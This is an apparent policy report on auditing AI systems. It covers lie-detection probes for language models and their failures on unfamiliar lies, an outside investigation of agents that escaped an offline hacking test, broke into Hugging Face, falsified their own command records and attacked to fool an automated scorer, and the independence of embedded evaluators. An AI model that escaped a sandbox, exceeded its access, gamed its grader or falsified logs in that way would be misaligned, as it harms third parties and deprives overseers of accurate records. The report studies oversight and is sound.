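The fakes were harder to catch when the company cheated more carefully. The researchers chose substitute inputs on which the model gave the opposite answer with similar confidence. In a trial version they ignored confidence, and detection was then nearly perfect from the numerical score alone. The size of the gains from deeper access therefore depends on this method of cheating, but outputs alone would probably fail to reveal other methods too. A real auditor might catch a switch in other ways, such as by putting the same questions through an ordinary customer account.

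The second result also limits the first. An auditor can measure a fairness gap from outputs alone only if the company returns the model's real answers, and may be unable to check that without more access.

### Detecting lies in language models

For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used four language models that anyone can download, with 24 to 72 billion parameters: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The transcripts came from Liars' Bench, a public dataset of honest and dishonest replies. A user asks whether a statement such as "Bishkek is a name of a city" is true, and in some cases the system prompt includes an instruction to deceive. A wrong answer counts as a lie only if the same model answers correctly without that instruction. The probe receives the question and the reply but never the system prompt.

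On average over the four models, a probe given 3,000 transcripts but no data from the hidden layers had an AUROC of 0.90. With data from one hidden layer, 100 transcripts were enough to reach 0.92, and 3,000 gave 0.98. The 0.90 result required grey-box access, because the probe also used the probabilities the model assigned to the words in its reply. With the reply text alone, the probe scored 0.86.

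| Model | Text only, 3,000 transcripts | Text and probabilities, 3,000 | With one hidden layer, 100 | With one hidden layer, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.798 | 0.883 | 0.849 | 0.961 |
| Gemma | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.930 | 0.984 |
| Llama | 0.877 | 0.915 | 0.936 | 0.984 |
| Qwen | 0.855 | 0.884 | 0.983 | 0.996 |
| Average | 0.863 | 0.904 | 0.924 | 0.981 |

How well extra data makes up for limited access varies considerably between models. For Gemma, 3,000 transcripts without access to any hidden layers were about as useful as 100 transcripts with access to one. For Mistral, they were about as useful as 180. For Qwen, no amount of data tested made up for the missing layer. A rule that based the required access on tests of Gemma would give auditors of Qwen too little access.

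Deeper access soon stopped helping much. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised the score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer by 0.01 or less, though Mistral's score kept rising with deeper layers. Making the probe 25 times larger raised the score by at most 0.035. Logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method, did about as well as the best probes in almost every case.

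The experiment may understate the benefit of more data. By 3,000 transcripts, the probe's training data already included every statement set aside for training, so the last transcripts added were mostly further replies about the same statements. New statements might have helped more.

The researchers averaged the activations over each reply and compressed them into 256 numbers, so the probe never received a whole layer, yet most of the benefit survived. Running all the training and test transcripts through the four models took only 2.4 hours of chip time in total. A company worried about security could perhaps supply such a summary for each reply without giving the auditor access to the weights. The auditor would then need a way to check that the numbers were genuine, since a company that can fake an answer might fake these too.

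### New kinds of lie

The researchers then tried the same probes on other kinds of lies, without retraining them. In one set, the user states a harmful purpose and the model falsely denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question. In another, the model picks a different answer from the one it normally gives. In the last, it says the opposite of what it usually says about itself, for instance that it is selfish instead of supportive.

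With full access and 3,000 transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the familiar lies to 0.67 on the new ones. On the wrong-option lies, the probes did no better than chance, scoring 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral. Performance on these lies peaked when the probe had word probabilities and fell as the researchers added hidden layers. Adding transcripts also lowered the average on new lies at full access, from 0.70 with 300 transcripts to 0.67 with 3,000, although some combinations of model and lie improved.

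The probes may have learned to recognise when a model is following an instruction to lie. That would explain why Llama's score fell least on the self-description lies, where the system prompt can also tell the model to lie. *Liars' Bench* reports that existing detectors systematically fail on some kinds of lie, especially when the transcript alone does not reveal the lie.

This is a serious problem for an auditor of a closed model. The lies that matter most are those the model tells on its own initiative, and nobody has thousands of labelled examples of them. An auditor would have to train a detector on lies that are easy to produce and hope it also detects the others.

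### An auditing game with human teams

Better evidence on open-ended searches comes from an auditing game, in which auditors look for a problem that the organisers already know about. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the game, in which teams tried to find a language model's hidden objective. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data found the objective, but a team that could only query the model through a programming interface (API) did not.

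The result supports Casper and colleagues, and the people who produced it had to decide for themselves where to look. But the successful team had both the weights and the training data, so the comparison can't show which was decisive. If the data alone was enough, the lesson for companies would be to open their training records rather than the model. Differences in skill between teams could also explain part of the result.

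In another study of deception, Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim found a smaller advantage. Detectors that use a model's internals did only slightly better than detectors that use only its text.

### From small and open models to the largest closed ones

Goyal and colleagues could experiment only on models they had full access to, because they had to compare the results from each level of access with the right answers. The classifiers in the first two tasks were tiny, with five inputs and three hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units. Even the largest language model they used, at 72 billion parameters, is well behind the best closed models of late 2026.

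Some of the results should hold for models of any size because they follow from the nature of the task. Anyone can estimate an average of outputs from enough genuine ones, and a yes-or-no answer does not show which question produced it. The exact figures are much less likely to carry over to other models. The value of one hidden layer differs so much between the four open models that it could be almost anything for a fifth. Only a company, or an outsider with white-box access to its model, could draw the same curves for a closed model.

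The tasks are also much simpler than many audits. The lies used for training are one- or two-sentence replies given on instruction. An agent that works for hours could mislead its user by leaving something out of a report or hiding a step it took. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, a summary of a workshop held by Brookings and Carnegie Mellon University, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) write that many existing evaluation practices are ill-suited to agents that act on their own over time. The probe's scores also come from one method of auditing, and a better method might achieve more with the same access.

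The three resources also exclude logs, documents and interviews, though Goyal and colleagues say others could add documents, logs or the length of the audit to the same framework.

The paper recommends that rules on auditing specify access, data and computing power together for each type of audit. It also allows for negotiation, since a company that refuses to open its model could offer more queries instead. The results support this exchange for a fairness audit, provided the answers are genuine. However, extra queries did not help detect switched answers when the auditor saw only the output, so the exchange would not work for that purpose.

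### Access is not yet evidence

In September 2026, leading AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access close to an employee's. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), published the same month, asked how to ensure that the results are useful. The lie detectors illustrate the difference between access and evidence. An auditor with access to six hidden layers could truthfully report a score of 0.99 for a detector that may do no better than chance on a different kind of lie. A reader might conclude from that score that the auditor would notice if the model lied.

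Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* suggests asking what someone claims about a system, what they tested, and what evidence shows that the test supports the claim. Here the claim might be that a model does not deceive its users. The test covered false answers to simple factual questions, most of which the model was told to give. To show that the test supports the claim, the auditor needs results on lies the detector was not trained on. Deeper access to the model does not by itself provide those results.

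Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise proposes that evaluators start from a company's safety claims and try to verify or falsify them. It warns that the new access may achieve little if evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Apollo hopes to do this work itself, but the warning fits the experiments, in which the value of access depended heavily on the task and the accompanying data.

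In 2024, Casper and colleagues asked auditors to disclose their access and methods, since readers need both to interpret a result. For a lie detector, auditors should also disclose which lies they used for training, which they held back, and how the detector scored on each kind.

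## The outside investigation of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models in an environment that should have had no internet connection. Hundreds of agents running on those models got out, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. On July 20, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible, and it announced this the next day.

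On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let three outsiders investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. OpenAI also used the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting the company's lawyers, while the METR team was there to form its own view and publish it. OpenAI gave the team more access than AI companies usually give outsiders, so the team's experience gives a fair idea of how much an investigator can learn with a company's consent.

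### The agreed questions

The agreement listed seven questions:

- Which models took part, and did OpenAI use them for anything besides testing?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What did they do, and in what order?
- How did they reason?
- Did they try to hide their actions?
- Did they work together?
- Did the test itself encourage the bad behaviour?

According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI asked for the last question. The other six resemble questions that METR had recently proposed for investigations of this kind.

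The agreement left out three topics from METR's proposal: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The last is a serious loss because in July METR had named the origin of an agent's "motives" in training and deployment as a central question for such investigations, as The Decoder reported. The agreement also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach, the quality of the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

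OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13. It said that a model had first gained administrator rights over an internal software service on June 26, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on July 13. The investigators had no mandate to check the claim about June 26, but Hugging Face's account and the agents' records supported the one about July 13. Nearly everything the investigators read dated from July 7 or later.

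### Six days on the premises

OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the message board the agents had used to communicate, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. It also gave them about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and unedited reasoning. The investigators spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not search the company's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI's staff retrieved it.

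The outside investigators could not query the main model, which powered about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution after the model had broken into another company, but it ruled out some important experiments. The transcripts show what the agents did, but somebody would have to run the model again to learn whether they would have behaved better with solvable tasks or gone further given the chance.

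METR took no payment, but the investigators used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models. They needed the credits because many transcripts were millions of tokens long, far more than three people could read. They delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, which made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. The investigators did not notice it lying, but wrote that they could not rule this out. An investigator with its own computing budget might have checked the work with another company's model, although OpenAI would have had good reason not to send transcripts from a secret model to a competitor.

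The investigation improved a great deal as OpenAI extended it. The first visit was meant to be the only one. The team began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, received about 200 more on request, and got the full message board late on the last day. In its first draft, the team said it could not draw confident conclusions. On August 3 the investigators asked for much broader data, but OpenAI said this would take substantial extra time and chose to continue with the data the team already had.

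During the second visit, on August 5 and 6, the investigators tested how complete their records were. In a random sample of 100 messages, 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of agent activity. It then used a simple search to collect a much fuller set of transcripts and invited the team back for August 15 and 16. With the new set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and nearly all the rest to an agent.

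The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified parts of the record of their own commands in about 7% of the transcripts. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the published report would have missed this. The investigators could not have insisted on a third visit, but they had some leverage because they had agreed to work with incomplete data only if they could describe the gaps. A company that wants credit for an outside investigation has a reason to avoid a report stating that the investigators saw only a third of the evidence.

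### Redactions and the published statement

OpenAI agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other information that was not already public. Where it did, the two sides looked for wording to tell readers what kind of material was missing.

The report opens with a statement that, except where the text notes it, "OpenAI redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." If OpenAI had removed something important and refused to let the investigators describe the gap, the investigators would have had to disclose that in the statement. Their assurance covers only the questions they were allowed to answer.

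The marked redactions include details of how OpenAI trained and used the main model, some quantities, and parts of the method for estimating how much data was missing. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI also limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version. The investigators paraphrased some of the others and left out at least one because they were not sure enough of its meaning to paraphrase it. It is hard to see what competitors would have learned from another 70 short excerpts, although they can learn from a model's raw reasoning in general.

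OpenAI also commented on the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, and the team made changes in response. The redaction statement does not cover these changes, and readers cannot judge their effect. OpenAI drew on the drafts for its own report, which the investigators did not see before both reports came out on August 26.

### What each report disclosed

The outside report changed the accepted explanation of the attack. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* acknowledges that its earlier coverage had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers to the test. The investigators found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers but believed that an automated scorer would also check how they got them, and that most attacked Hugging Face to learn how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's account is that the agents inferred that Hugging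 Face might host material relevant to their tasks, including solutions.

The investigators also counted about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. They found that between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did. OpenAI's report was less specific about the agents' behaviour. It omitted the prompt and the actual messages that its staff had shown at a security conference earlier that month, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The outside report summarises the instructions, which told agents to use only the specified weakness.

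OpenAI, however, disclosed much more about what happened before and after the attack:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed that agents were reaching the internet without permission.
- **June 27:** A security alert led staff to the message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **July 5 to 7:** Staff found that agents had taken administrator control of the software service. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its hacking tests two days later. The leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand the significance of the message board.
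- **July 19:** Agents, some of them running on a different unreleased model, gained administrator control over part of OpenAI's research infrastructure. This set off the alert that led OpenAI to discover the attack on Hugging Face.

The most damaging facts about OpenAI's conduct thus came from OpenAI itself. It deserves credit for publishing them, but the METR team did not check them. Even the June 27 decision, which fell within the agreed dates, was outside the seven questions. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response" and says it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents.

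The explanation of how the behaviour arose also depends on OpenAI's own account. The company says it had trained the main model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, and that some of this training happened while the earlier message board was in use. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that collaboration training might explain why agents took orders from one another, but the investigators could not pursue this further.

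### The dispute over the terms

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy group Encode AI, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local (2026) that the researchers' report "did a good job" but barely touched on OpenAI's organisational failures. He said it was still unclear what the company knew and when. Platformer drew attention to the days after July 13 and quoted the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who wrote that the public evidence did not rule out that agents had set up lasting hidden operations inside OpenAI, or even copied out their own weights. Patel doubted that they had. An outside review of the records up to July 19 might have settled the question.

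Commenters on online forums were harsher. Some called the team far too small. Others objected to calling a report independent when the company under investigation could redact it and decide whether to invite the investigators back. One argued that the investigators should have demanded the earlier records and publicly withdrawn if OpenAI refused. Several critics praised the investigators' work and blamed OpenAI for the terms.

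In OpenAI's defence, Platformer noted that US law did not require the company to publish so much detail, and that it had also let researchers in voluntarily. OpenAI also extended the visit twice and supplied data that made the findings worse for it. The company's critics found plenty to use in the report. Common Dreams, for example, reported on an opinion piece in which Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI used the findings to argue that the agents had been trying to hide their cheating. Common Dreams added that the agents hid it from OpenAI's human workers. That added claim goes too far, since the investigators found that the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer and only rarely thought about evading people.

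If the investigators had withdrawn in protest, the public would probably not have learned the corrected account of the motive or found out about the falsified records. On the seven questions, the investigators had nearly complete records and were frank about the weaknesses of their analysis. But the critics are right about the scope, and the investigators made no finding on whether OpenAI should have stopped the tests in May or June. METR's description of the exercise as an "excellent precedent" deserves some caution because METR hopes for more invitations.

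### Why California did not require a report

Under California's SB 53, AI companies have to report only "critical safety incidents". Goyal, Cen and Ho explain in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that the law defines these narrowly, in terms of death, bodily injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), even losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face caused neither, and the agents were being evaluated at the time.

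State officials judged that the attack fell below the reporting threshold. A spokesperson for the Governor's Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident. The state's attorney general has announced an investigation. Members of Congress have also demanded key records from OpenAI, with little success.

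Staying silent might not have protected OpenAI for long. Hugging Face had already disclosed the break-in and, in its investigation, had found the address of one of OpenAI's internal servers.

### What an accident board would have had

Some of the forum critics wanted the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has when it investigates air accidents. The law gives the NTSB powers that the METR team lacked.

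| | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI | NTSB after an air accident |
|---|---|---|
| **Notification** | OpenAI chose to disclose the attack | Aircraft operators must report accidents at once, along with certain serious incidents in which nobody is hurt |
| **Scope** | Seven agreed questions about 18 days | The board decides what to examine, including management and regulation |
| **Records** | Data that OpenAI supplied on request | The board can enter the site, inspect records and issue subpoenas; the operator must preserve the evidence |
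| **Witnesses** | Nine researchers who agreed to talk | The board can compel testimony |
| **Equipment** | No use of the main model | The board can examine and test the aircraft and its parts |
| **Report** | OpenAI could remove non-public information | The board controls the text; companies can submit their own analysis, and the law protects trade secrets, with exceptions for safety |
| **Money** | No fee, but about $400,000 in credits from OpenAI | Congress funds the board |
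| **Remedies** | Outside the scope | The board publishes recommendations, which it cannot enforce |

The NTSB also relies on the companies it investigates. Manufacturers and airlines help to establish the facts because they know their machines best, but they take no part in the board's analysis. The help that OpenAI's staff gave the METR team would therefore be normal in an accident investigation, but the company would not control the questions or the text, as OpenAI did. Under the voluntary arrangement, however, the investigators published four weeks after they first arrived, whereas a major air accident investigation often takes a year or more.

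An investigator with similar powers could have demanded the records from May and from the days after July 13. It could have required OpenAI to preserve the main model and, if safe, run it in a sealed environment. It could also have questioned the staff who let the test continue on June 27.

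## Embedded evaluators and the test of independence

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI investigating one incident. Within weeks of their report, the heads of several AI companies promised a more lasting arrangement, in which outsiders called embedded evaluators would work inside the company with access close to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, set out the idea in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted every leading AI company to admit such a team permanently to check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during and after training. He said Anthropic would do so whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar promise, and Satya Nadella of Microsoft supported the idea, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).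 Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis also called for embedded evaluators.

Amodei suggested METR as a possible evaluator and pointed to a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes the pledge and rejects the comparison because bank supervisors work for the government and a bank cannot send them away.

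### Five questions about independence

An evaluator can be independent in one respect and not in another, so it helps to ask separate questions:

- Who selects the evaluator?
- Who pays?
- Who sets the questions?
- Who can end the arrangement?
- What ties of money, ownership or employment connect the evaluator and the company?

A company that selects its own evaluator can choose a lenient one. An evaluator that needs the fee has a reason to please the company. Limiting what an evaluator may assess can matter as much as influencing its conclusions. At OpenAI, the METR team was free to reach its own conclusions but had no mandate to judge the company's safeguards. If the company can end the arrangement at will, the evaluator may soften its report to make sure it can write the next one, even if nobody asks it to.

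Under the September pledges, the AI company selects the evaluator and can end the arrangement. The other three answers vary.

### The open letter of September 18

The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR and AVERI, responded to the pledges with an open letter. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets five conditions:

1. **Independence.** Evaluators keep full editorial control and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. The company does not own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and pays them nothing that depends on their findings.
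2. **Different viewpoints.** The company embeds several organisations with different expertise and lets them report where they disagree with each other or with its staff.
3. **Transparency.** Evaluators publish their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company limits its non-disclosure agreements. It may redact only for a limited time and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
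4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators need protection from lawsuits over unflattering findings, and funding that will continue after them.
5. **Access.** Evaluators get the same systems, data, tools and rooms as senior employees who do comparable work, and can talk to staff one to one. The company may withhold sensitive data about customers and other third parties.

More than 100 people signed in a personal capacity, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The heads of Transluce and AVERI and a member of METR's policy staff also signed, and their organisations could gain from the access the signatories demand.

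The letter leaves the company a good deal of control. The company can choose its evaluators, pay them and end the arrangement, although the condition on retaliation would rule out ending it because of an unwelcome finding.

### Anthropic's paid and unpaid evaluators

On the day the letter appeared, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Faculty will try to make models misbehave, assess whether they pursue the aims their developers intended, and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of evaluation.

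The arrangement is hard to reconcile with the letter's first condition. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that no customer has a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, than Accenture. That commercial relationship is significant other business by any ordinary reading. Anthropic was open about the payment and said that pooled or government funding would be better but did not yet exist. It also acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Accenture is so large that it may not depend on one client's fees, but if it invests $1 billion in evaluating AI companies, it will need them to hire it.

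Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, then announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the METR team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic supplies their equipment and workspace and can require them to redact some sensitive findings.

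In the same update, Anthropic gave its own definition of independence, under which evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR takes no fee, so it comes closer to financial independence than Accenture, though Gyges objects that METR's free use of the companies' models is worth millions of dollars. METR could not do this work without Anthropic's computers, offices and data, so probably no embedded evaluator can be operationally independent.

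### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The first substantial product of this closer relationship, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on November 5. It examines how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI. The work took 11 weeks between August and October, so much of it came before Anthropic announced the embedded team. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR had internal performance data on released and unreleased models, figures on staff and computing power, employee surveys, and interviews with about 15 employees. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

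METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the previous pace. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

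No outsider could have produced this estimate from public information, and readers cannot check much of it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

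Independence matters most when, as here, the company has removed the evidence from a report. Readers who could otherwise examine the reasoning for themselves, whoever wrote it, have to rely on METR's judgement and good faith. People did rely on METR's judgement. AP (2026) reported the finding as the work of an independent monitoring group, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes how the assessment led some people in the field to call for new regulation.

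### OpenAI's first four assessors

OpenAI announced its own programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It calls the evaluators "assessors" and chose four organisations for different tasks.

| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Apollo Research** | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
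| **Goodfire** | Monitoring and debugging training by studying the models' internals | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers; also publishes findings |
| **METR** | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within that run; OpenAI also plans a second assessment, of its monitoring |
| **Transluce** | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; a public report on released models only |

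The terms differ considerably from what Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs.

Transluce obtained some protection in return. It will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise states that the right to explain its conditions and limits in public is an essential part of Apollo's agreement.

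Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. She said staff "tell you what you're missing." Apollo may talk freely only to employees on an approved list. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. This could deter employees whose concerns are about OpenAI.

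OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can also ask to speak to people not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. The assessors' descriptions support that. Transluce, for example, will see unedited reasoning and at least one model that exists only inside the company.

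In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme because OpenAI did it voluntarily, but finds that it does not meet the pledge Altman made on September 12. He notes that OpenAI presented it as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, companies promised in the accord to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, a promise that is much easier to keep than one of employee-like access.

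Goodfire differs from the other evaluators because its main audience is OpenAI's own staff, who will use its findings to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but it is closer to consultancy than to oversight.

### AEF-1 and its gaps

The Forum had already written a standard for independence, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). Under AEF-1, the company under evaluation must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including shareholdings. A checklist turns the conditions into questions that an evaluator can answer in its report, such as whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. METR, Transluce and SecureBio were early adopters, and Transluce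 will use AEF-1 to document the terms of its OpenAI pilot.

Apart from the rule on control, AEF-1 deals with conflicts of interest mainly through disclosure, so much depends on what its checklist requires to be disclosed. Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who had criticised the Forum's ties to the AI industry in late November, thinks it requires too little. The only known reply to his first article from the Forum's side came from people involved in the project, who pointed him to AEF-1. His follow-up, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published on December 3, examines the standard and finds gaps that conflict-of-interest policies in other fields closed long ago.

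The question about employment covers only jobs held at the time of the evaluation, so it leaves out a job that ended a month earlier or a job offer for the month after. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. Bak-Coleman's main example is METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR answered "No" to the question about simultaneous employment even though one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

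That answer was correct, and METR itself disclosed the job talks that Bak-Coleman cites, which is more than the question required. There was still a conflict, because a person who might soon work for Anthropic was helping to assess it. Bak-Coleman's better evidence of missing disclosure is the case of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI for METR and worked on METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. According to Bak-Coleman, the report's checklist does not mention Cunningham's earlier job. Evaluators and companies can agree to go beyond AEF-1. OpenAI's rules for its November pilot, for example, provide for cooling-off periods as well as conflict disclosures.

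AEF-1 does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which now assesses OpenAI and received an investment from Anthropic in April 2025. He accepts that the public announcements do not show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it. The example shows only a possible conflict, but an unusual one, because Goodfire's staff will study the internals of OpenAI's models while an investor in Goodfire builds competing models. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

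Bak-Coleman illustrates the problem of family ties with a hypothetical founder who gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and then evaluates it with money from their father's charity, while the father invests in the company. No specific question in the checklist would reveal any of this. A real case arose after the Hugging Face investigation. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had concluded, but did not say when he and OpenAI began to discuss the seat. There is no evidence that they did so during the investigation, but a rule covering close relatives' prospective positions would have required someone to ask.

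Bak-Coleman also objects that an evaluator's donors may hold stakes in AI companies without anyone having to disclose them. For example, Gyges reports that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder whose main backers are investors in Anthropic, had paid for that programme. Gyges suspects a tacit understanding that the money would go to METR, but admits having no proof. The grants don't show that any donor influenced METR's findings, but readers of a report on Anthropic would reasonably want to know about them.

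Evaluators' hope of being invited back is harder to deal with, and Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1 cannot address it. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access, but have not settled the details. Transluce may therefore be writing its first report while negotiating the terms of the next assessment. Disclosing this pressure, as Wijk and colleagues did, informs readers but does not reduce it.

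### Where the skilled people come from

Most of these ties exist because few people know how to test whether an advanced model is deceiving its developers, and many of them learned at AI companies or work closely with people who did. Curi reports that an Anthropic employee recently left to join METR, and that AI companies and safety officials defend such moves by pointing out that the research community has always been small. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

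A general auditing firm could not easily take over. Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish test results, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on those tests. An auditor with no background in the subject would probably have to rely on the company's staff to explain what the evidence meant.

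Access makes independence harder to maintain, because a company shows its secrets to people it trusts, and that trust usually comes from having worked together before. Apollo had carried out joint research with OpenAI before its pilot, and METR had spent a year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports. The evaluators who see the most are therefore likely to be those with the closest relationship to the company. Some White House officials and AI executives already consider the safety groups too close to the leading companies.

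The alternatives have conflicts of their own. Accenture comes from outside the small field of AI safety research, but it is Anthropic's contractor and a major customer. Musk has suggested that American and Chinese companies review each other's models, which would expose each company's secrets to its rivals. Gyges proposes that METR hire an accounting firm to publicly review its conflicts of interest. That would cost little compared with the assessments themselves, and it would help readers judge how much weight to give a conclusion whose evidence they cannot see. It would not address the difference in staff size, since METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands.

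The case for embedding is still strong, because tests of a finished model come too late for dangers that arise during development or internal use. Apollo Research gives the example of a model that tries to corrupt the training of its successor. An evaluator inside the company can also examine how staff respond to warnings.

The Forum's letter describes embedded evaluators as a complement to public transparency and to wider access for other researchers. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could do more to protect AI companies than people. An embedded team that lends a company credibility but learns little would fit that description.

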